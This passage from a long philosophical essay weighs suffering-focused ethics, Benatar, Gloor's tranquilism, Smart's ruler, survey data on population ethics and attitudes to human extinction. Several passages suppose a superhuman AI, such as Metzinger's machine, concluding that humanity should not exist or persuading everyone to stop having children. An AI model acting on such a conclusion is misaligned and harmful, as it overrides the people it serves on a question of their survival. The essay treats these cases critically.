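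Ord thinks cases like Popper's conflate suffering with being worse off than others, because a person who is suffering is usually also worse off. To separate the two, he imagines choosing between sparing a very happy and fortunate person some minor pain and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would rather help the wretched person may really be a prioritarian, who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. For a prioritarian, raising one person's wellbeing from −50 to −40 does more good than raising another's from 40 to 50.

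This accounts for part of Popper's intuition, but probably not all of it. Many people would not accept an hour of torture in exchange for a week of bliss. Concern for the worse off can't easily explain that, since the same person would get both.

### Making people happy and making happy people

If a couple know that any child they conceive will live in constant pain and die at three, nearly everyone thinks they have a strong reason not to conceive. If another couple know that their child would be happy, few people think it would be wrong for them to stay childless. Philosophers use the term "procreation asymmetry" for the view that there is a reason not to create miserable lives but no matching reason to create happy ones. Jan Narveson summed up the second half of this view in 1973 when he wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

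That neutrality is hard to make consistent. Suppose Ann could exist with a welfare of 5 or 10, or never exist. If adding her at 5 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding her at 10, then the world with Ann at 5 is as good as the world with Ann at 10. But the second world is better for Ann and worse for nobody. A defender can answer that worlds with and without Ann are impossible to compare. That removes the contradiction, but it lets us say very little about how to rank futures that contain different people, as nearly all possible futures do.

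The asymmetry may also be about duty rather than value. Conceiving a happy child may be good even if parents have no duty to do it. Such a duty would require a lot of them, since raising a child takes about twenty years. Ord points out that many people believe both that happiness can outweigh suffering and that nobody is obliged to increase happiness.

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the South African philosopher David Benatar draws the much stronger conclusion that coming into existence harms anyone whose life contains anything bad at all. He argues that if a person exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, the absence of her pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of her pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. On his view, she would therefore avoid something bad and lose nothing by never existing. In support, he observes that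 we are sad for people who suffer in a distant country but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

Benatar seems to judge the two absences by different standards. If the absence of pain can be good without being good for anybody, the absence of pleasure could be bad without being bad for anybody. If we ask only what is good or bad for the person, neither absence is good or bad, because there is no such person. Benatar defends his asymmetry by saying that it explains our judgements about the two couples. A limit on parents' duties explains them too, and it doesn't imply that eighty happy years with one stubbed toe are a harm to whoever lives them. Sotala and Gloor note that Benatar avoids the problem with neutrality, but only by taking the more extreme position that a new life is at best neutral, and is neutral only if it contains no suffering.

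### A mind that lacks nothing

Benatar holds that missing out on pleasure does not harm someone who never exists. Gloor (2017), in *Tranquilism*, argues that it also does not harm existing people who don't feel the lack of it.

Gloor holds that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if it contains no craving, by which he means a conscious need to change something about that experience. The stronger the craving, the worse the moment. His scale therefore runs from perfect contentment down to the worst agony, with no positive half. In his view, pleasure is useful because it drives out cravings, but someone who is calm and has no cravings is equally well off. He takes the idea from Buddhism and the Greek philosopher Epicurus.

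Gloor imagines someone lying half asleep at three in the morning, warm and comfortable, who learns that the most intense pleasure of her life is available nearby. She would have to walk through the cold for a minute to get it, and she would forget everything by morning. Gloor thinks it would be perfectly fine for her to stay in bed, but if pleasure were good in itself, staying would be a mistake.

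The obvious objection is that pizza is better than potatoes. Gloor replies that this comparison is made from outside, and that someone completely absorbed in eating his potatoes isn't making it, so nothing is wrong for him at that moment. The great moments of a life, such as holding one's newborn child for the first time, are harder cases. Gloor says much of their value comes from what they mean in the course of a life, and that the same feelings would lose most of their appeal if they rested on fake memories.

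That is true, but it doesn't show that what remains is worth no more than a warm bed. The absence of a craving also doesn't prove that nothing better was available, since a boy who has never heard music doesn't crave it but is still missing something.

Gloor's view also implies that dreamless sleep is as good as the happiest hour anyone has ever had. The populated neutral world, which sounds dreary, would be perfect, and so would the empty one. Gloor accepts these implications only as judgements about experiences. He doesn't offer tranquilism as a complete moral theory, and he allows that people's goals, including staying alive, may matter separately.

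In *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, Ajantaival (2021) treats tranquilism as one of a family of theories on which things are good only because of what they prevent. "Better" always means less of something bad, whether that is suffering, craving or unmet need. On these theories, a nurse's life can still be enormously valuable because she relieves pain, but no amount of bliss inside a sealed box could make the box worth creating if it had no effect on anything outside.

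Christoph Fehige, a German philosopher, developed a version of this idea for preferences in 1998. Suppose someone gives Kate a pill that makes her want the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House to be red, and then paints the tree red. She has gained a satisfied preference, but Fehige doesn't think she is any better off than if everyone had left her and the tree alone. He thinks the important thing is that people have no frustrated preferences.

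Critics reply that, on this view, a year in which a person got everything she wanted would be better for her than a century in which she got everything but one thing. Ajantaival answers that people don't live in isolation, and that the woman who lived for a century could do far more for others. This explains why other people should want her to live for a hundred years, but not why she should want to, and most people would want the other 99 years even if they were alone.

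### Four forms of negative utilitarianism

Negative utilitarianism makes the priority of suffering into a complete rule of conduct. The right act is the one with the best outcome, and what makes an outcome best is mainly or entirely how little suffering it contains. Ord distinguishes four forms. If H is the total happiness in a world and S the total suffering, the total view gives the world a value of H − S. The four negative forms replace this with other rules:

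- Weighted: the value is H − wS, where w is greater than 1. Happiness can outweigh suffering, but it takes more of it.
- Absolute: the value is −S. Happiness has no value except when it reduces suffering.
- Lexical: the world with less suffering is always better. If two worlds have equal suffering, the one with more happiness is better.
- Threshold: some suffering is so great that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. The world with less of that suffering is better, and happiness can outweigh only lesser suffering.

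Three of these theories can be compared using the same illustrative figures as before, 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering in the present world. The weighted form here gives suffering three times the weight of happiness.

| Outcome | Total view | Threefold weight | Absolute form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present world continued | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 120 = −20 | −40 |
| A flourishing world without suffering | 100 | 100 | 0 |
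| A populated neutral world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An empty world | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the total view, the present world is better than an empty one. It is worse if suffering counts more than 2.5 times as much as happiness, as it does with a threefold weight. Critics since R. N. Smart have inferred that a negative utilitarian ought to destroy the world. Supporters of the lexical form would rank the flourishing world first and the present world last. Supporters of the threshold form would do the same if the 40 units of suffering include some that nothing can outweigh, as they surely would if the figures described the real world.

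The weight given to suffering greatly affects how much risk someone should accept. Suppose superhuman AI would bring either the flourishing world or a painless end to all life. On the total view, launching it is better than carrying on only if the chance of the empty world is below 40%. With a threefold weight, launching is better at any risk, because even the empty world is an improvement. A supporter of the absolute form wouldn't care which world came about. These results change if a failed launch could also create great suffering, which would count three times over under the threefold weight.

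However much weight suffering is given, a world whose inhabitants feel neither suffering nor happiness still scores zero, the same as an empty world. Only a further value, such as knowledge, variety or the existence of minds at all, could make one better than the other.

Giving suffering extra weight may also not go far enough for some people who favor doing so. In one hypothetical world, 10 billion people have excellent lives at +90 each, for a total of 900 billion. In another, 20 billion people live in torment at −100 each, and 3 trillion others have lives barely worth living at +1 each. The second world's total is 3 trillion minus 2 trillion, or 1,000 billion, so it is better on the total view. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Ajantaival emphasizes that minimalists avoid it. People who give suffering triple weight still face it, because the second world would again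 be better if it had 7 trillion people at +1 instead of 3 trillion.

### Utopia, potatoes and a pinprick

Ord objects to each form. He argues against the absolute form by imagining a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, that is about to lose nearly all its happiness. The inhabitants will feel no pain, but their only pleasures will be listening to muzak and eating potatoes. Someone who held the absolute view would have no reason to prevent this, even if doing so took almost no effort.

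The lexical form gives happiness enough value to break ties, so its supporters would save the utopia. But suppose one of the inhabitants pricks her thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose, and the scent gives her more pleasure than the thorn gives her pain. If the only way to prevent the pinprick were to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes, supporters of the lexical form would have to do it, even though the woman herself would be far worse off.

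A minimalist can reply that the inhabitants of utopia would lose nothing of independent value. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) says that positive well-being doesn't exist. When he says it was good for someone to recover from an illness, he means only that she would otherwise have been worse off. This view is consistent, but it implies that a life of love and discovery is no better for the person who lives it than a painless life of muzak, which few people who picture the two lives will believe.

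The threshold form is more attractive because its supporters can accept pinpricks for the sake of joy but still refuse to accept torture for any amount of it. Ord thinks Pearce holds something like this view, since Pearce has written that no amount of happiness could "notionally justify" Auschwitz. Ord distrusts the word "justify" because it suggests that somebody caused the suffering to produce the happiness, which would be monstrous even if the happiness were greater.

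Ord also has a formal argument. Suppose a hundred barely noticeable steps lead from a pinprick to extreme agony, and each step makes the pain at most twice as bad. The agony is then at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as bad as the pinprick, which is a vast but finite number. If some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick, 10³⁰ times as much should outweigh the agony. Ord argues that anyone who rejects this conclusion has to accept a sudden jump, for instance that one of two nearly identical pains is infinitely worse than the other.

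One possible jump is the point at which pain becomes unbearable and a person would do anything to end it. That is a real change in the mind, but it has no exact threshold, and it is odd for an infinite difference in value to depend on a vague boundary. A better reply is to put a ceiling on the value of happiness. Suppose each extra billion happy people adds half as much value as the billion before. All possible happiness then adds up to less than twice the value of the first billion, while suffering adds up without limit. Some amount of suffering therefore outweighs any amount of happiness, without a jump between neighbouring pains. Ord allows for a limit of this kind but finds it very unintuitive. A drawback is that the hundredth billion people would count for almost nothing, even though their lives were as good as anyone's.

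### Ten units of joy for five of pain

Supporters of the weighted form avoid all of this, but they have to say what they are weighting, because there is no natural unit in which one amount of happiness equals one amount of suffering. Benthamite, who makes short videos about effective altruism, suggests defining the units physically. One unit of happiness would be the most happiness that a brain made from a certain number of particles could feel, and one unit of suffering would be the most suffering that a brain made from the same number could feel. This gives the numbers a meaning, but the same particles might be able to produce far more intense pain than joy. A weight on suffering would then partly correct for a poor choice of units.

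The natural alternative is to measure happiness and suffering by people's own trade-offs. If someone would regard an hour of a certain pleasure followed by an hour of a certain pain as neutral overall, the two are equal in size. Ord thinks this is the only way to make the weighted form coherent, and he uses it to argue against the view. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. Each person would be better off by 5. But if suffering counts three times as much, the trade scores 10 − 15 = −5, so everyone would have a duty to stop it. A smaller weight would forbid only trades in which the happiness and suffering are closer in size, including some that everyone rightly wants. People make such trades all the time, as when a hungry man stays to see the end of a film.

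A defender could apply the extra weight only when comparing one person's suffering with another's happiness. Someone could then weigh her own pain against her own joy without it, but justifying her pain would take more joy if the joy went to someone else. This fits Popper's remark about one man's pain and another man's pleasure, and it seems close to what many people believe. But it is a claim about fairness rather than the claim that suffering matters more than happiness, and the totals H and S wouldn't be enough to apply it, because they don't record who suffers and who is happy.

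Tranquilists can instead answer that the hungry man stays because leaving would give him a stronger craving than hunger does. That may be true of him, but it is a less convincing explanation for a woman who is perfectly content at home and goes out in the rain to hear a singer because she expects to love the performance.

Ord also counts it against negative utilitarianism that, as far as he knows, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported it. In *Thoughts on Ord's "Why I'm not a negative utilitarian"*, Knutsson (2016) disputes this and names several who have defended it or something close to it. The more important reply is that the total view has unpleasant implications of its own. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, a group of researchers who give priority to suffering, even Gustafsson, who has written a paper against negative utilitarianism, concedes that many of the usual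 objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism. Anyone who rejects the weighted form because of the hungry man at the cinema still has to explain why it is acceptable for 20 billion people to be in torment.

### The case for symmetry

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer take the opposite side in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), where, as Gloor describes it, they suggest a strong symmetry between suffering and happiness. They are hedonists, who think pleasure is good and pain bad because of how each feels. If the feel of pain is enough to make it bad, it is hard to see why the feel of pleasure shouldn't be enough to make it good. Gloor objects that this leaves out people's goals and the meaning they find in life. That is a fair objection to hedonism, but it doesn't count against symmetry.

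Someone who thinks equal amounts of suffering and happiness matter equally can still explain why torture seems to outweigh almost any pleasure. The worst pains may simply be more intense than the best pleasures. A predator can end an animal's chances of breeding in a second, but the animal can hardly gain as much in that time, so natural selection may have favoured stronger pain than pleasure. If a minute of torture is −100 and a minute of the best pleasure is +10, ten minutes of that pleasure balance one minute of torture, without giving extra weight to either. There are also practical reasons to put suffering first. Ord thinks that relieving it is often a more effective way to do good than making happy people happier, and that nearly all classical utilitarians would agree.

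If the descendants Pearce imagines could feel pleasures far beyond today's, any priority suffering has because of its intensity would shrink or vanish, but any priority based on its moral weight would remain.

### What people answer

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments, with 5,776 participants, designed to find out which explanation fits ordinary people's judgements. In the first, 474 Americans imagined either a world of 1,000 people, some feeling as if they were falling in love and the rest as if under torture, or a world where everyone alternated between the two feelings. They then said what percentage of happiness would make the world's existence better than its non-existence. The average answer in both cases was about 75%, or three parts happiness to one part suffering.

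Torture is presumably more intense than falling in love, so this doesn't prove that people give suffering extra moral weight. In a later experiment with 278 people, the researchers described mild feelings and stipulated that the good and bad ones were equal in intensity, so that an hour of each would leave a person neutral overall. Participants still wanted about 60% happiness on average, or roughly 1.5 times as much happiness as suffering. But a large group gave the two equal weight. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants thought that 50% or 51% was enough.

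The present world in the table scores 100 − 60 = 40 with a weight of 1.5, but −20 with a weight of 3. The wording of the question can therefore determine whether people's answers imply that the world is good or bad.

It isn't clear that these answers measure how much weight people give suffering relative to happiness. In another experiment, 356 people used a scale from −100 to +100, with mild feelings close to zero. They said that about 72% of the population would have to be extremely happy to outweigh extreme suffering in the rest, or about 82% if the happiness was mild. If mild happiness is +1 and extreme suffering is −100, a population of 820 mildly happy people and 180 in extreme suffering has a total of 820 − 18,000 = −17,180. Participants who thought such a world worth having can't have been multiplying the number of people by the intensity of their feelings, even with equal weights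 for happiness and suffering. They may mostly have been comparing how many people were happy with how many were suffering.

People also demand much more happiness to make up for suffering when they have to act. Caviola and colleagues mention an earlier pilot study in which 14 people considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused, and all but one said that no number of people feeling pleasure would be enough. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey in which people wanted roughly 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would create a new world. Some of this caution may be reluctance to cause harm, which people can feel even if they think the resulting world would be good.

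The procreation asymmetry, the view that a future person's suffering is a reason not to create them but their happiness is no reason to create them, had less support than philosophers might expect. In two experiments, 157 and 369 people rated the effect of adding one person to a world on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely happy person to an empty world scored 5.64, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 2.38. Both are about 1.6 points from the midpoint of 4, so participants thought adding the happy person was about as good as adding the unhappy one was bad. In an earlier study, the economist Dean Spears found that only 15% of people thought a future child's suffering was relevant to a couple's decision but its happiness was not.

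These results are evidence against defending the asymmetry, or the absolute form, as common sense. They can't show that a moral view is true, and some of the answers are plainly confused. When participants compared 1,000 people at −100 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90, they tended to prefer the second world because its average was better. Yet when asked in general terms, they said it was bad to add unhappy people. They paid somewhat more attention to totals when encouraged to reflect. The economist David Reinstein, who organised an independent evaluation of the paper, called it "a strong start" that needs follow-up before anyone can be confident about what people in general believe.

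Participants also rated adding a person whose life would be exactly neutral. In a world that already held 10 billion neutral people, they thought it made almost no difference, with an average of 4.04. In an empty world the average was 4.25, a slight preference for adding the person. No theory that counts only happiness and suffering can explain why one neutral life should be better than none.

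## Would an empty world be the best world?

For someone who cares only about suffering, an empty world and a world full of happy people who never suffer are equally good. She has reason to prefer the empty world only if she also believes that an inhabited world will always contain some suffering, or at least that nobody could rely on it to stay free of suffering.

People who believe an empty world would be best face an objection that is about seventy years old. Their view seems to imply that anyone who could empty the world ought to do so.

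### Smart's ruler

R. N. Smart made the objection famous in *Negative Utilitarianism*, where he imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill all of humanity instantly and painlessly. The absolute form of negative utilitarianism, which Smart was attacking, would require the ruler to use the weapon if doing so left less suffering than any other choice. Smart thought this plainly wicked and concluded that the theory must be wrong. Knutsson points out that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already published a similar argument in 1955, against a theory of his own.

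Smart thought the theory also had absurd implications for single deaths. A painless death spares a man any future toothache and illness, so a negative utilitarian would have to call it a benefit to him. His family would grieve, but on this theory they ought to be glad for him. Society would still need some rule against murder to prevent fear and disorder, but a government could meet that need by issuing licences to kill.

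Popper, whose remarks had prompted the paper, also believed in tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, so he might have objected that a ruler who kills everyone is intolerant. Smart answered that a negative utilitarian objects to tyranny because it causes misery in the long run, and nobody would be left to suffer after the weapon was used.

A defender might instead deny that the weapon would end suffering. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering, perhaps in greater numbers, and nobody would be left to help them. But Smart could change the story so that the weapon ended all sentient life for good. The defender must then either accept the act or find something wrong with it other than the suffering it causes.

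Smart thought ordinary utilitarians could easily object to the loss of the happiness the victims would have had. He added in a footnote that conscious experience may be so remarkable in itself that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it. He found this thought harder to fit into any utilitarian theory, and wrote that "the metaphysics of this feeling are odd". The people who told researchers that an empty world would be slightly better with one neutral person in it may have had a similar feeling.

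### Killing everyone and replacing them

Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, have the same problem. He takes up an argument that the philosopher Dale Jamieson described in 1984. If only total welfare matters, a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy new people replace them. If the new people would be happier, or there would be more of them, killing everyone becomes a duty.

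Suppose the present world contains 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and someone could replace its inhabitants with a larger population.

| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Total view | Counting only suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive carries on | 100 | 40 | 60 | −40 |
| A larger population replaces them | 300 | 140 | 160 | −140 |
| Nobody replaces them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

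Traditional and negative utilitarians would both have to kill everyone now alive. The traditional utilitarian would then have to replace them with a larger population, while the negative utilitarian would have to leave the world empty. Each would regard the other's choice as a catastrophe.

Knutsson thinks the traditional utilitarian's killing is more objectionable than the negative utilitarian's. People accept killing most readily when it prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down a badly injured animal or a police officer shoots someone about to attack a crowd. But hardly anyone thinks it is right to kill to make room for someone happier.

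But in his examples, the one who dies either benefits from dying or is about to hurt somebody. Most of the people Smart's ruler would kill want to live and threaten nobody. Killing them is more like shooting a healthy bystander to spare some strangers pain, and few people would accept that either.

Knutsson's most vivid case is a paradise without any suffering, whose inhabitants a traditional utilitarian would have to kill if slightly happier beings could replace them. The case supports negative utilitarianism less than it seems to. By his definition, an act is right under negative utilitarianism if no alternative would leave less suffering. Nobody in this paradise would suffer whether or not they were killed, so killing them all would be permissible, and it would become a duty if one of them were otherwise going to have a mild headache.

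Utilitarians of both kinds can say that killing everyone would never be best in real life, or that people should follow firm rules against killing instead of calculating consequences. Knutsson finds these replies no stronger for one theory than for the other. Neither reply shows that the killing would be wrong if it did turn out to be best.

So his argument works well against a traditional utilitarian who cites Smart's ruler as a reason to prefer their own theory. But someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed will think both theories fail in the same way, and now has a reason to reject both. The same is true of anyone who has to choose goals for a superhuman AI. An AI that cared only about total welfare might decide that happier beings could make better use of the resources present people were using, and one that cared only about suffering might decide that present people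 should not exist.

The argument is also about killing, so it does little to show whether an empty world would be good. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish utilitarian, imagined a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot, and asked why humans shouldn't step aside for beings who could live better than we do. As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never suggested killing anyone to bring this about. A person can condemn both kinds of killing and still think a sky full of happy robots would be better than an empty one.

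### Metzinger's machine

In Metzinger's scenario of a benevolent superintelligence that concludes that non-existence would be best for future beings on Earth, the question is what would be good for those beings and not whom anyone may kill. Metzinger offers no prediction and proposes no killing. The machine's conclusion rests on five claims:

- It is a moral authority, and humans recognise it as one.
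- Nearly all creatures on Earth have more bad experience than good.
- Suffering matters more than happiness.
- An "existence bias" prevents humans from seeing that their lives are bad.
- Nobody can suffer from never having existed.

Metzinger stipulates that the machine is a moral authority, but he doesn't believe there are moral facts for it to discover. In his view, moral sentences are neither true nor false. He treats the machine as an authority only because it understands what humans value and can work out how to make their values consistent.

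A highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be benevolent. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) speculates about the principles a sentient superintelligence might apply to humans. He has little confidence that more conscious beings would have better morals, partly because power corrupts. He is more confident that they would draw finer moral distinctions than humans do and disagree with one another more. He admits that he has no empirical evidence for any of this. But if he is right about the disagreement, one superintelligence might recommend an empty world while another, equally intelligent, recommended a full one, and humans would have to decide which to believe.

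The machine gives suffering priority because it finds that suffering is more than the reverse of happiness, since it brings an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control of oneself. It also notices that humans think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier, and infers that they value reducing suffering more than increasing joy. That is a big step, because what is most urgent isn't always what matters most. A fire is the most urgent thing in a town, but preventing fires isn't the town's purpose. Metzinger leaves open whether the machine would give suffering absolute priority, and whether it would consider non-existence the best state or only the lesser evil.

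If the machine is right that most experience is bad, the case for an empty world hardly depends on giving suffering priority over happiness. With 100 units of happiness and 140 of suffering, even someone who weighs the two equally would prefer an empty world. If life is good on balance, the case depends entirely on that priority.

The existence bias explains why humans would reject the machine's conclusion. Metzinger traces it to evolution and compares it to what the Buddha called the craving for existence. This plausibly explains why people fear death even when their lives are miserable. But explaining where an attitude comes from doesn't show that it is mistaken. Evolution also explains why agony feels unbearable, but that doesn't make agony harmless. Nor is wanting to live a factual belief that could be false. A woman who knows exactly how much pain to expect and still wants to live may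 have made no error.

The machine is right that nobody can suffer from never having existed. An empty world would therefore have no victims, but good lives could still add something of value. The machine also says that non-existence is in the best interest of future beings. A being who never exists has no interests, so the machine presumably means that these beings would have bad lives if they existed. That depends on the claim that life on Earth contains more bad than good.

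### Is life on balance bad?

Some evidence about human lives comes from the polling company Gallup, which asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. The average answer is about 5.5, slightly above the midpoint, but the scale doesn't show where a life stops being worth living. If that point is 5, the average life is barely worth living, whereas if it is 2, most people are far above it, although the average in Afghanistan has recently been below 2.

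A more direct method is to ask people at random moments what they feel. In 2015 the psychologists Debra Trampe, Jordi Quoidbach and Maxime Taquet reported results from more than 11,000 users of a French-language phone app. The users felt positive emotions about two and a half times as often as negative ones, and joy was the most common emotion.

This is decent evidence against the machine's claim, at least for people like those users. But it measures how often people have good and bad feelings, not how strong those feelings are. If the bad ones were on average three times as intense, suffering would still outweigh happiness. Even a small amount of agony could change the result. If people spent 99% of their time at +1 and 1% at −100, the total would be just below zero. People who are starving or in agony are also unlikely to answer questions on a phone.

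Metzinger's machine could also say that the existence bias distorts people's answers. Benatar likewise thinks people are too optimistic to judge their own lives well. This is a reasonable worry about the ladder, but it has less force against the phone survey, because someone who reports feeling anxious at three in the afternoon isn't defending her decision to go on living.

Knutsson would reject the survey for a different reason. He says he finds nothing in his own experience that he would call better than neutral. At moments that others consider high points, such as major accomplishments, he has mostly felt relief. He doesn't insist that people who report joy are observing themselves badly, and he thinks the disagreement may be about how to label experiences. But if joy is only a name for feeling less bad than usual, no survey could show that life is good on balance, and the claim that life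 is bad depends on which feeling someone has chosen to call neutral.

The machine's claim also covers animals. Knutsson cites the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields, who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10.

| Animals, from worst to best life by Shields's rating | Shields | Norwood |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens kept for their meat | −8 | 3 |
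| Caged hens | −7 | −8 |
| Pigs | −5 | −2 |
| Dairy cattle | 0 | 4 |
| Beef cattle | 2 | 6 |

Shields also gave fish −7. Knutsson acknowledges that these scores are two people's judgements, and he thinks Norwood's are too optimistic. Norwood and Shields agree about caged hens, but they are 11 points apart on chickens raised for meat, the most numerous of these animals. They therefore disagree about whether those chickens' lives are worth living.

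For wild animals, which vastly outnumber humans and farm animals, existing models are consistent with either answer. The evidence therefore counts somewhat against the machine's view for humans, supports it for many farm animals, and is inconclusive for the great majority of creatures. Even if the machine were right about all of them, its finding would be an argument only against lives as they are now, not against lives that someone had made much better.

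### What the designers put in

Gloor doubts that Metzinger's scenario can show what a wise machine would conclude, because he thinks there is no uniquely correct way to teach a machine ethics. He cites Brian Tomasik, another writer on reducing suffering, who compares expecting AI to solve ethics with expecting mathematics to solve it, since flawed inputs lead to flawed outputs.

The machine could recommend an empty world only if its designers had allowed it to reach conclusions that nearly everyone rejects. Gloor thinks people might accept such a machine if it could eventually persuade them, by honest argument alone, that it had understood their values better than they did. If it couldn't, they would have to choose between trusting how they had set it up and trusting their own conviction that its conclusion was unacceptable.

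Designers could keep a superhuman AI from deciding that an empty world is best by ruling out in advance any conclusion that the wish to go on existing is a bias. But people have often been badly wrong about morality, and an AI with that rule could never tell them if they were wrong about this. Without the rule, they might get moral "progress" unrelated to anything they cared about. Honest argument is also less of a safeguard than it sounds, because an AI that argued far better than any human could probably make a convincing case for either side.

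Gloor would leave the scenario as a thought experiment and look for a future that people with very different values could support. He gives three conditions for it:

1. Support for it is as broad as possible, and people pursue it cooperatively.
2. It contains comparatively little suffering.
3. The plans for reaching it include safeguards, so that a small mistake doesn't lead to something far worse than if nobody had aimed for an excellent future.

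Universal anti-natalism probably fails the condition of broad support. A future in which AI removes suffering while people and their descendants flourish could meet it, if that future were rich enough to appeal to many moral outlooks. Gloor warns that an outcome close to ideal may be very unlikely. People who care most about suffering may therefore achieve the most by working on the safeguards, because a utopia with some serious suffering would still be much better than a future with astronomical amounts of it.

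These conditions are about which future to work for, and they don't show that an empty world would be worse. Someone could privately believe an empty world would be better and still agree with Gloor's advice.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Some philosophers who study human extinction distinguish going extinct, a process or event, from being extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short, but they disagree about whether being extinct would be bad.

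On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that causes it, so if everyone freely decided not to have children, nothing bad would have happened, even though humanity would end. Jan Narveson held a view of this kind.

On further-loss views, being extinct is bad as well, because of everything that will then never exist. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought it would be the greatest crime imaginable if everyone refused to have children. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the step from 99% of people dying to everyone dying is much worse than the step from peace to 99% dying. The losses may include happy lives, scientific knowledge that nobody will complete, or the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons. Samuel Scheffler adds that valuing something partly means wanting it to last,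 and without people there would be no more singing, friendship or jokes.

Pro-extinctionists think extinction would be better than continuing to exist. Benatar thinks so because of the suffering in life, and some environmentalists think so because of what humans do to the rest of nature. In the nineteenth century, the German pessimist Eduard von Hartmann argued that humanity should keep developing science and civilisation until it discovered how to end all life in the universe, though he had no idea how this might happen. He may have been the first person to welcome progress as a way to reach an empty world.

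Each view gives different answers about extinction caused by AI.

| What the AI does | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone violently | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Terrible for the same reasons, and worse because of what will never exist | Terrible while it happens, but better afterwards |
| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Bad only if death can harm someone who never notices it | Very bad, because of what will never exist | Most would condemn the killing but prefer the result |
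| Persuades everyone, by honest argument, to have no children | Not bad in itself | Very bad | An improvement |

Even people who freely chose to have no children might suffer as a result. The last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after them, and many of their projects, such as writing a history of their town, would lose their point. Benatar allows that creating some new people might be justified to make the decline less miserable. A superhuman AI could nurse the last people, but it couldn't give them a reason to finish those projects.

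The meaning of "human extinction" also matters, because some philosophers count as human any descendants with at least our moral status, even machines. In this sense, a conscious superintelligence that counted as such a descendant could murder all eight billion people alive today without causing human extinction. Two people can therefore agree that extinction would be a disaster but want quite different futures.

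*Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues against views on which humanity's existence has value in itself, beyond the welfare of future lives. If humanity could survive only in misery, this value would still be a reason to keep bringing miserable people into the world, even though humanity's survival would do them no good. A defender could reply that the value is real but too small to justify so much misery. It might still be enough to make a world of exactly neutral lives better than an empty one.

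### How people judge extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether most people see extinction as Parfit did. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. Participants who thought more highly of humanity's likely future considered extinction worse.

The main experiments asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. Anyone who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

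Other participants read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future. A fourth described that future as better than today in every conceivable way, with no wars, crime, depression or sadness. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

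| Version | 1,251 Britons | 855 Americans | 196 Oxford students | 71 people devoted to reducing extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people at first think mainly about the victims, and that by this measure losing 80% of people is nearly as bad as losing everyone. When the catastrophe causes sterility instead of death, people more easily notice the future humanity has lost. But in the American sample, the difference between the sterility version and the basic one could have been due to chance.

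The answers about the wonderful future are the most relevant to an empty world, because that future is close to a flourishing world without suffering. When told that extinction would prevent it, most participants judged its loss to be worse than the deaths of 80% of humanity. The wording may have exaggerated the effect, since only this version also mentioned that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever. Nobody asked participants about a neutral future.

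*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports similar attitudes in the United States and China. In three surveys with 185, 143 and 251 participants, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years. Between 6.5% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons American participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

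Most participants had imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, so some of their answers were about the process of going extinct. On average, though, they considered even painless extinction bad. Few people would welcome an empty world, but roughly a quarter to a third don't call it bad, which is more than the usual discussions of the subject might suggest.

### Why people who prefer an empty world reject killing

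Almost everyone who thinks an empty world would be better opposes killing anyone to bring it about. Benatar accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, an environmental group, has the motto "May we live long and die out".
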